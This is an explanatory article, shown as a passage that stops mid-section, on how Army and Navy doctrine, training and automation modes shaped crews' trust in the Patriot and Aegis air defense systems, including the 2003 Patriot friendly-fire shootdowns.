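# How Army and Navy Doctrine Shaped Crews' Trust in the Patriot and Aegis Weapon Systems

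## What are Patriot and Aegis, and what is well-calibrated trust?

Patriot and Aegis are American air defense systems. Each has a radar, computers and guided missiles that let a crew find aircraft and missiles in flight, work out which are hostile and shoot them down. The U.S. Army runs Patriot from trucks and trailers, and the U.S. Navy runs Aegis from cruisers and destroyers. Both systems date from the early 1980s and can go from detecting a target to launching a missile with no further human action if the crew sets them up that way.

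The Army and the Navy wrote different rules for using that ability and trained and staffed their crews differently. Crews in both services have shot down aircraft by mistake. Comparing Patriot and Aegis is therefore a useful way to study how far an organization's rules and habits determine whether its people trust a machine too much or too little.

### The two systems

Patriot's basic fighting unit is the battery, which takes about 90 soldiers to operate, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A battery has one radar, a control station, generators, a communications mast and typically six to eight launchers. The radar searches for targets, tracks them and guides the missiles. It steers its beam electronically across one sector of the sky rather than rotating.

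Only the control station is staffed during a battle. It is a shelter on the back of a truck, with two consoles for an officer and an enlisted assistant, and a third position for a communications operator. In the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual from the years when aircraft were the main threat, one console operator starts and monitors engagements while the other protects friendly aircraft. A battalion coordinates up to six batteries from a similar shelter. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a later manual chapter, places a tactical director and an assistant at the consoles there.

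Aegis does the same work at sea. Its SPY radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System*. Patriot's radar covers one sector, whereas an Aegis ship's four antennas cover all directions, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *AN/SPY-1 Radar*. Computers combine data from several sensors into one file for each object, and operators then select a weapon. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, says that going from detection to engagement takes seconds.

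An Aegis crew tracks contacts and controls weapons from the combat information center, a room that holds far more people than a Patriot shelter. The Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) lists eleven air defense positions on a cruiser directing air defense for a group of ships. The positions include tactical action officers, anti-air warfare coordinators, an identification supervisor, an electronic warfare officer and a missile systems supervisor.

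### How a radar echo becomes a target

When the radar consistently detects an object, the system opens a track, a record of the object's position, speed, altitude and identity. The crew bases all its later actions on the track, so an operator who follows procedure perfectly can still fire at the wrong object if the identity in the track is wrong.

According to the 1987 manual, Patriot's software assigns each track an identity by scoring its location, speed, radio replies and jamming against criteria that soldiers enter beforehand. A track gains points for being in a safe-passage corridor and loses them for entering a prohibited zone. Every few seconds the software totals the points and labels the track friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The point values are fixed, but the crew can choose among three sets of them, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The label therefore depends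 partly on human choices, some of them made hours earlier by people who could not see the aircraft.

Patriot identifies aircraft partly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. If an aircraft gives a valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military version, Patriot labels its track a "true friend" regardless of other clues. Operators can revoke that label but cannot assign it by hand.

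A missing reply is much weaker evidence. The transponder may be broken or carry the wrong code, or the equipment that sent the query may be at fault. Under the procedure in the U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, which covers a shoulder-fired missile, a wrong reply or none at all makes the target unknown, and if the querying set gives no tone at all, it is defective or disconnected. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a similar warning from a 1991 manual by Navy trainers. The manual told crews that the equipment could well be malfunctioning and that they should get friendly aircraft to the contact. But the same passage ends by telling them to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes.

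After identification, Patriot's software checks whether the rules in force allow an engagement, ranks the eligible targets by threat and works out which ones the system can engage. A launcher fires, and the radar guides the missile toward the target. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

### What the machine and the crew do in each mode

Patriot has separate settings for identification (manual or automatic) and engagement (semi-automatic or automatic). An Aegis crew gets comparable behavior by activating programmed rules. The table follows the comparison by Kahn and colleagues and adds details of Patriot from the Army's 1987 manual.

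| Level of automation | What Patriot does | What Aegis does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks objects; labels every new track unknown | Detects and tracks objects | Weigh location, speed, IFF and electronic emissions, then assign an identity |
| Automatic identification | Scores each track and assigns an identity | Sends IFF queries in a set area, assigns identities and removes false tracks, each under a separate rule | Set the criteria beforehand, then watch for errors and correct them |
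| Semi-automatic engagement | Lists the most threatening targets in order | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew ("Auto SM") | Order each engagement |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at eligible targets from its list | Fires at targets that meet set parameters ("Auto-Special") | Nothing, unless the engagement is a mistake; then stop it in time |

The last two rows differ in what happens when nobody acts. In semi-automatic mode the system holds its fire until a person authorizes a shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person halts it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, calls the first control "in the loop" and the second control "on the loop". Control "on the loop" is also called supervisory control, which means watching an automated process and intervening when it errs. The operator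 must stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, and must know enough about the situation to recognize the rare error. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this.

Published descriptions of Patriot can fail to distinguish between its semi-automatic and automatic modes. The CSIS profile describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous, with a human needed only for the final launch decision. That description fits the semi-automatic mode but not the automatic mode in the Army's manual, in which operators mainly monitor the system and can override it.

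Semi-automatic mode does not guarantee an independent human judgment either. Identification and engagement have separate settings, so a crew can leave identification to the software and engage by hand. The operator who presses the engage button then approves a shot at something the software has already labeled hostile. If the operator lacks the time or skill to question the label, the approval adds little. Hawley goes further and argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

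The two designs also differ in how finely a crew can adjust them. Aegis crews can switch on the identification rules one at a time or together. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode mostly all-or-none, with few points where operators can influence an engagement once it has begun. Patriot crews have some control in advance, through the identification criteria and limits on where the system may fire.

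### Rules of engagement, and two meanings of "doctrine"

Whatever the mode settings allow the machine to do, the crew must also follow the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, and on whose authority, a unit may fire. A battery may therefore lack permission to shoot at a target that its computer is ready to engage. Under the U.S. Army's air defense publication *ATP 3-01.8*, commanders at every level have a duty to ensure that their soldiers follow these rules and the law of war.

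On Patriot, part of this permission is a weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets and the crew enters into the system. Under "weapons free", the software may automatically engage both unknown and hostile tracks. Under "weapons tight", it may automatically engage only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold", it engages nothing automatically, although an operator can still fire at a hostile track manually. Different statuses can apply to different blocks of airspace at the same time. An aircraft with a dead transponder and too few points to be classified as friendly or hostile would be unknown everywhere, but the software could fire on it automatically only in a weapons-free area.

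The two communities use the word "doctrine" for different things. In the ordinary military sense, it means a service's published guidance on how its forces should fight, including how a weapon is normally operated. One example is the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), whose preface describes the contents as "doctrinal how-to-fight guidance". Soldiers read this kind of doctrine, and commanders can depart from it when circumstances demand.

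On an Aegis ship, "doctrine" can also mean doctrine statements, which are rules the crew programs into the system to tell it which tracks to identify, flag or engage, and under what conditions. All the Aegis entries in the table above are doctrine statements. Once a statement is active, the system applies it to every track that fits, including tracks the crew did not have in mind when they wrote it. Below, "doctrine" alone means published guidance, and "doctrine statement" means the programmed rule.

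### Trust, over-trust and automation bias

Trust in a machine is well calibrated when people rely on it as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Relying on it more than that is over-trust, and relying on it less is under-trust. In air defense, either can kill people. An over-trusting crew may fire on a friendly aircraft because the system mislabeled it, and an under-trusting crew may dismiss a correct warning and let a missile through.

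Researchers have paid more attention to over-trust than to under-trust. Almost none of the over-trust studies reviewed in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) mention under-trust. But other experimenters have found what they call algorithm aversion, in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when it still performs better than human judgment.

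Automation bias is narrower than over-trust. It is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to do nothing when it gives no prompt, despite available evidence that this is wrong. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist prompted pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of those pilots shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A pilot on autopilot may miss a drift away from the planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the discrepancy.

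In a control station, a crew would make an error of commission if it fired at a track labeled "hostile" while another unit was reporting by radio that the track was a returning friendly jet. It would make an error of omission if it ignored a lookout's report of an incoming missile because the screen showed no threat.

Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and defer to the machine anyway. The remedies may well differ, because someone who did not look might need better habits or a lighter workload, while someone who saw the evidence and deferred has a mistaken idea of how good the machine is.

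By their definition, an operator shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. Following a wrong label that no other available information contradicts is an error, but not automation bias. They also exclude cases in which the workload was unreasonable or the operator had no time to check. Kahn and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean over-reliance in general. The stricter definition is harder to apply to a shootdown because it requires knowing what the crew could see and how many seconds it had. Without those facts, however, we cannot tell a biased crew from an unlucky or badly equipped one.

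### Why the same machine can deserve different trust

The phrase "in the situation at hand" matters a great deal in the definition of calibration, as the following example illustrates. Its numbers are invented and describe neither Patriot nor Aegis.

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of hostile missiles "hostile", and also gives that label to 0.1% of friendly aircraft. If there are M missiles and F friendly aircraft, the crew should expect 0.95 × M correct hostile labels and 0.001 × F false ones. The share of hostile labels that are right is then:

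0.95M ÷ (0.95M + 0.001F)

| Objects in the sky | Correct "hostile" labels expected | False "hostile" labels expected | Share of "hostile" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missile, 1,000 friendly aircraft | 0.95 | 1 | about 49% |
| 1 missile, 10,000 friendly aircraft | 0.95 | 10 | about 9% |
| 100 missiles, 100 friendly aircraft | 95 | 0.1 | about 99.9% |

Only the traffic changes from row to row. The classifier has the same error rates throughout and would get the same score in a test. Once there are more than 950 friendly aircraft for every missile, a hostile label is more likely to be wrong than right.

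The absence of a warning, by contrast, becomes less reliable as missiles become more common. In the first row, only about one unflagged object in 20,000 is a missile, so a crew can safely pay little attention to unflagged objects. In the third row, about one in 21 is a missile. A crew under heavy missile attack should believe nearly every warning and still worry about missiles the system has missed.

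Experience can therefore mislead a crew. A crew that gained its experience in the third situation would have seen the system be right almost every time. If it kept that confidence when there were many friendly aircraft and almost no missiles in the sky, it would badly over-trust the same equipment. A crew used to false alarms in peacetime could trust the system too little on the first day of a war.

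The arithmetic is simpler than real air defense. It treats error rates as constant and errors as independent, whereas one faulty transponder could make an aircraft look suspicious to every battery it passes. It also leaves out the consequences of firing or waiting. A label that is right half the time might justify firing if a missile would otherwise strike within seconds, but it would be a poor reason to fire if a radio call could identify the target. Calibration concerns how strong the evidence from a label is, while the rules of engagement set how much evidence a crew needs before it shoots.

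### Similar machines, different institutions

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army organized itself to favor the system's decisions and the Navy to favor human ones. Both services have shot down aircraft by mistake, and the Navy had the deadliest accident. In 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with nearly 300 people aboard. The cruiser's crew had reported a military aircraft descending, while the ship's system showed it climbing. In 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter.

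The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have much the same functions, but the two services prepared their crews to treat them differently. Crews in both services fired on aircraft they should have left alone, so it is unclear what the institutions contributed.

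## How did the Army come to rely on Patriot's automatic mode?

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use its automatic engagement mode, according to Hawley. By 2002, an Army manual called automatic engagement the default. Between those dates, the Army began using Patriot to shoot down ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to handle step by step. The Army also cut the training that might have taught crews when to doubt the system.

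Hawley is the main source for this history and took part in it. He worked on the early studies of Patriot, warned against the automatic mode in 1992, and led the Army's research on operator vigilance after Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. He therefore has an interest in showing that his warning was right. Army manuals and official investigations support parts of his account, but he is the only source for other parts.

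### Software from a nuclear missile defense system

A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the logic for the automatic mode from Safeguard. Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Once a person gave the go-ahead, its computer ran most of the battle.

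That design was reasonable for Safeguard, which would have intercepted the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would have been there to hit by mistake, and a wasted shot would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly fighters, airliners and drones, so its software has many more chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

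The engineer's remark is Hawley's only evidence that the logic was inherited, but his criticism of the automatic mode does not depend on where the logic came from.

Hawley worked on a series of studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it reached its first units. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way to fight, but the studies suggested that the software was too "brittle" for that, at least against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley says that this is why the first guidance ruled the mode out. The Army kept it in the system anyway, because it was available from Safeguard and might prove useful in some Cold War emergencies, such as an attack too large for a crew to handle shot by shot.

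The U.S. Army's 1987 manual does not clearly confirm that early ban. Its description of the control station says that operators choose automatic or semi-automatic engagement according to their unit's standing procedures, and it states no preference for either. This counts against a general ban but does not disprove one, because the manual covers operations and training and refers readers to a companion volume for doctrine and tactics. The Army may also have relaxed its guidance in the three years after Patriot entered service.

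The manual shows how much the Army expected from automation. It calls Patriot the first "fully automated" American air defense artillery weapon, credits the system's single radar with the work of nine radars in comparable systems, and says the system needs fewer people. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that developers also expected automation to reduce training and remove many of the human errors seen in older systems. He thinks both expectations were wrong.

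### The 1991 Gulf War

The Army designed Patriot mainly to stop aircraft. Upgrades that began in 1988 gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Crews first used that ability in the 1991 Gulf War, when they used the automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds.

Hawley does not fault them for this, because a ballistic missile engagement involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one. He accepts that Patriot's semi-automatic mode could not have handled such an engagement. He also warns of under-trust, in which operators hold the system back during a mass missile attack. His objection to the automatic mode had always concerned aircraft, and success against Scuds did not answer it, because a Scud is much easier to classify than a jet with a broken transponder.

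The Army nevertheless came home very confident in the system as a whole. Hawley describes a culture that emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He says several of the phrases he quotes come from the classified reports of the boards that investigated the 2003 shootdowns, so his description is probably not based only on his own impressions.

Patriot's performance in 1991 is disputed. In April 1992, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a House committee a statement on optical evidence that Patriot had often missed. Later that year, he and a colleague published a critical review of the Army's study of the system's effectiveness. Hawley cites both documents but takes no side.

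The dispute does not much affect the question of trust, because people in the Army became confident because they believed Patriot had succeeded, whether or not it had. Even a perfect record of hitting Scuds would have been little evidence of how often the software might label a friendly aircraft as a missile. If Postol was right, the Army's confidence had even less basis.

Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, which was mildly reassuring on that second point. But Hawley mentions several reports of close calls in which the automatic mode misclassified or misidentified tracks. He calls them anecdotal and does not say how many there were.

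According to Hawley, a series of operational tests showed that Patriot's automated logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training and tactics did not take it into account. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but its testers never checked whether they could. Crews and commanders continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

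### Hawley's 1992 warning

In 1992 Hawley was at Fort Bliss, Texas, then the home of the Army's air defense school, working on a project about automation in command and control. The project led him to the research on how people supervise automated systems, and he concluded that the Army would have trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode.

His later summary of that research suggests what worried him. Operators who rarely control a system by hand are slower to notice when something goes wrong, and then slower to take over. If the system works well for a long time, they stop making checks they should make. More automation also tends to increase the training they need, because they have to understand how the software reaches its decisions to know when to overrule it.

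Hawley urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious but, in his words, "got nowhere". To focus those conversations, he wrote a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which applied the research to air defense. He did not publish it. The project ended late that year, and he moved on to other work.

After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. Hawley recalls a senior warrant officer from the investigating team telling him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

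Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the prediction was. Hawley and two colleagues published a version of the paper in 2005, after the accidents. In 2007 he described that version as a technical report his team had prepared to support its investigation, and in 2017 he dated the first draft to 1992. Both can be true, but a reader of the published text cannot tell which parts date from the first draft. Hawley says specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with a system, but weak at predicting how many or when.

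The Army also had a formal program, MANPRINT, that was supposed to catch this sort of problem during development. Hawley's team went back through its assessments of Patriot and found that the early reviewers had concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and had relied heavily on questionnaires. The methods changed little as the system grew more automated. Reviewers missed two bigger problems: operators were losing effective control over engagements, and they needed much more expertise than the Army was giving them. When tests did show operators struggling, the usual response was to call it an isolated training issue that could be fixed later, but the fixes mostly didn't happen.

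The Patriot assessments never mentioned the Vincennes shootdown either, although human factors researchers had discussed it widely. Hawley uses "we" when he describes what his own profession missed, which makes his account somewhat more believable than if he had blamed only the people who ignored him.

### What the 2002 manual called the default

Army doctrine paid more and more attention to missiles during the 1990s. In its 1997 manual, the U.S. Army called tactical ballistic missiles "perhaps the most alarming air threat" outside the old Cold War theaters and listed 15 countries that had deployed them. The same manual still made Patriot responsible for stopping every type of airborne threat, including aircraft, and warned commanders that even a small air force could cause them serious difficulty.

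The next edition, FM 3-01.85, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, instructed users that Patriot's default was to fight in "automatic engagement mode", according to Kahn and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. GlobalSecurity.org's list *Army Field Manuals* dates the manual to 13 May 2002, less than a year before the invasion of Iraq.

It is less clear whether this default applied to aircraft. Kahn and colleagues quote only one full sentence from the manual, about how little time the user has to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. They also contrast the default with manual and automatic identification, but identification is a separate setting, so the contrast does not show what the manual's instructions for aircraft were.

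The default probably covered ballistic missiles only. Hawley describes batteries in 2003 as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could automate ballistic missile engagements separately from others. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. If the Army had wanted automatic engagement for everything, those crews would have been departing from the standard way of fighting. This is still an inference, because it does not rest on the wording of the default instruction itself.

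Even a missile-only default would not have kept aircraft safe, because Patriot applies its missile procedures to whatever it has classified as a missile. If the software misclassifies a jet as a ballistic missile, the jet is subject to automatic engagement too. The safety of aircraft therefore depended on accurate classification, which was in doubt after the operational tests.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, provides better evidence that the Army favored automation in practice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found in its 2005 review of Patriot that the Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster. This finding supports Hawley's description of Army practice with evidence from another source.

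The change may also have been more gradual than in Hawley's best-known account. In 2017 he traced the trouble to the first time crews switched to automatic against a Scud. Ten years earlier he had written that developers and users "edged into" the situation as each upgrade added more automation and left operators with less to do by hand. If so, no one ever had to decide that Patriot crews would become supervisors, which would help explain why the Army never redesigned their training for the new role.

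### Training and staffing

According to Hawley, the Army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less after the 1991 war, though he gives no figures for either change. He describes two other weaknesses, the reliance on drills and the habit of putting inexperienced people in key positions, as traditional in the air defense branch.

The drills made sense for much of a Patriot unit's work. Soldiers have to pack up the radar, launchers and generators, move them and set them up again, and this goes best when everyone has practiced a fixed sequence many times. But the Army taught the air battle in much the same way. The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns criticized this training for emphasizing "rote drills" over high-level judgment. A crew that has only practiced routines will handle a normal track well but will have had little practice at recognizing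 one that does not make sense.

Certification made this worse. A crew had to be certified before it could join the unit's operational rotation, and Hawley says that training focused on getting crews certified rather than on building their skill. Evaluators checked whether crews performed the routine drills satisfactorily. A crew that passed and its commander both had good reason to think the crew was ready for combat, although the evaluation had not tested whether either could tell when the system was wrong.

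Army personnel practices then limited how much crews could learn on the job. Hawley wrote in 2017 that soldiers still did not stay in hands-on air battle positions long enough to become truly proficient. The branch also tended to place inexperienced people in the battery's control station and the battalion's command post, the two places where someone could question a bad engagement.

The 2002 manual allowed more demanding practice but did not require it. According to its chapter *Force-Projection Operations*, training before a deployment "may include" mission rehearsals on simulators that can portray the air and missile threat in the theater. The value of a simulator depends on the scenarios that instructors run, and Hawley doubts that routine sessions prepare operators for the extreme situations in which they most need to step in.

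The emphasis on missiles may also have weakened crews' skill at sorting aircraft. Hawley makes the general point that operators lose abilities they seldom use, and he observes that the Army used Patriot primarily against ballistic missiles after 1991. But he does not measure how well crews could sort aircraft before and after the change, so the loss of skill is a plausible guess.

These practices and the automatic mode reinforced each other. If the machine seems to run well with little human input, long training looks like a poor use of a soldier's time. A crew with less training has less basis for overriding the machine, so it leaves more decisions to the machine. As long as no one gets hurt, the shorter training seems to have been enough.

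### Who could give permission to fire

A Patriot battery normally needs permission from an Air Force controlling authority to engage a target. The battery answers to its battalion, which usually belongs to an air defense brigade, and the Air Force authority is above both, as Hawley shows in a diagram of the system. This arrangement makes sense because the Air Force also controls many of the friendly aircraft that Patriot might hit.

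Army doctrine writers took the danger of friendly fire seriously. They wrote in the 1997 manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, that rules of engagement, weapons control orders and similar measures are meant "to reduce the possibility of fratricide", the military term for killing one's own side.

These controls depended on communications. Under the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, a battalion's computer could exchange data with only one higher headquarters at a time, because with more than one, the software could not determine whose commands to follow. A light in the command post showed the state of the link to each battery. It was green if the battery was acknowledging at least 90% of messages and red if it was acknowledging fewer than half. If jamming or enemy action cut off the battalion, or if the command post was moving, the batteries could keep fighting without the battalion's supervision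 by sharing tracks and engagement decisions directly with one another.

Outside control was also limited by time, because a ballistic missile often leaves a battery too little of it to ask the Air Force for permission and wait for a reply. Hawley makes this point about a stricter rule that the Air Force imposed later in the 2003 war, which required specific authorization for every shot. He thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

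Until then, crews could also fire in self-defense without that authorization. This exception mattered most for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and could destroy the battery's radar and kill its crew while they waited for permission.

But crews usually relied on Patriot's own classification of a track to know that they were under attack. If the software misclassified a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the crew would believe they were in danger and would be allowed to shoot without asking permission. The Air Force controllers, who might have known that the aircraft was friendly, would then have no part in the decision.

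## What happened in the 2003 Patriot incidents, and what did investigators conclude?

On the third day of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew used the self-defense exception to fire on a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado that their system had labeled an anti-radiation missile. A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18C.

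Five official bodies examined these events: an RAF board of inquiry, U.S. Central Command (the headquarters that ran the war), an Army board, the Defense Science Board and the Army Research Laboratory. The Army board's reports and the full Defense Science Board report are classified, so the public record consists of summaries, a few quotations and press reports. Some basic facts remain unsettled in that record, including which mode the system was in.

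### The RAF Tornado

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile struck it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in London, so sources give both dates. The jet was at 17,938 feet and had just begun its descent. Both men aboard died instantly.

The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF board's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They got no reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and fired, as the self-defense rules allowed.

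The label came from very broad criteria. Patriot recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes the Tornado's descent as much steeper than a normal landing. But the board found that the jet was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to the base, which means an aircraft could follow coalition procedures and still meet Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile.

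A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any query during the mission. The board's best explanation was a power failure that the cockpit warning might not have shown. The board also concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. Procedures existed for returning with a failed transponder, but the crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

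Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. It is uncertain how much this mattered, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.

The battery was also short of communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. Its only contact with battalion headquarters was a radio relay through a neighboring battery that had voice and data links, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognize a friendly jet with a broken transponder. It also suspected that the missing links had made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes.

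Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to respond. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. Neither explains when the period began. The minute might run from the first missile symbol to the expected impact, and the ten seconds might be what remained after the checks, but this is a guess. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) places the jet about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. That implies a supersonic speed of 960 miles an hour, which is improbable for a jet coming in to land, so the minute may be a rough figure.

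The crew should be judged less harshly if they had ten seconds rather than a minute, since a minute might have let them contact the battalion through the relay, while ten seconds left time for little more than reading the screen. The board believed that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew's operating mode is also unclear. The RAF summary does not name the mode, but describes a crew who decided to engage and then launched, which fits semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues report that a person approved the shot in some of the 2003 incidents. But the Defense Science Board (2005) calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", and Hawley's account of what units did next implies that some were using automatic engagement. These statements can all be true if this crew left identification to the software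 and ordered the shot themselves.

### The F-16 and the empty control station

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88, a missile that homes in on radar signals, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy missile system.

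Press reports add that nobody was at the controls. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says the crew had left the system to run automatically while they took cover, and that the radar mistakenly identified the jet as a foe. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says they were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire and had left both radar and launcher on automatic. Neither outlet names a source for the crew's absence, and the official summaries do not mention it. If the reports are true, the crew had decided earlier to leave a system that could fire by itself running in airspace full of friendly jets, and made no decision during the encounter. The incident then would not show how far they trusted the display, because they could not see it.

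Patriot did not fire at the F-16. A battery's radar can track an aircraft without the system engaging it, but the pilot could not have known whether this one would. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the jet but may have thought the radar was Iraqi. Coyle thought the pilot was right to fire.

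Other pilots had similar scares. Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, describes aircrews dropping chaff, maneuvering hard and calling frantically for someone to get a Patriot radar to break its lock. The loss of the Tornado and these radar locks had damaged trust among the people Patriot was supposed to protect, while its own crews were still being told to rely on it.

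### The F/A-18C and the standby launchers

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot could fire, so they had batteries put their launchers in standby. The system could stay in automatic engagement mode and keep classifying tracks, but it could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready.

This made the system safer as long as the launchers stayed in standby, but it also changed the effect of making them ready. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must still order the shot after a launcher is ready. In automatic mode, the software would fire a ready launcher at any eligible track, so standby status was the last safeguard against a launch. Commanders had made a routine equipment setting function as the trigger, although the term "ready" still suggested a precaution.

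Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk near Karbala, in central Iraq, when Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

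Central Command's published summary, if quoted accurately, fits Hawley's account that the order concerned the state of the launchers. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of an NBC report and so a poor source, quotes the summary as saying that the command center ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles then launched. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) obscures this distinction by reporting that the center ordered the launch of two missiles. The NBC copy also quotes a finding that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, though the summary did not say how.

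The crews had unusually strong reasons to believe the track was a missile. According to The Washington Post, one battery reported a missile, and the command center designated the same flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and judged that it was aimed at the battery. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

Three matching reports are good evidence only if their errors are independent, and here they may not have been. Hawley says that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Postol, the physicist who had disputed Patriot's record in 1991, suggested in *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) that batteries set up close together had picked up one another's radar signals, generating false targets. If so, the batteries' closeness helped cause the error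 they shared, and their reports did not independently confirm one another.

It is also unclear whether Patriot misclassified the jet as a missile or tracked a missile that did not exist. Central Command said that operators took the F/A-18 for a missile, as did Hawley in his earlier writings. In 2017, however, Hawley said that the track was false and that the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. Postol also thought that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the jets. In Hawley's 2017 account, the crew did not misidentify White's aircraft, because they were firing at a false track and not at his jet.

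#### What the crews already knew about false tracks

The most detailed account from inside the battalion is *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a reporter who lived with the unit before the shootdown. It describes false missile tracks appearing repeatedly on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the war. Once, a contractor's employee burst into the command post shouting, "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An officer wrote daily reports on the problem, which he said went to higher command. The contractor's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

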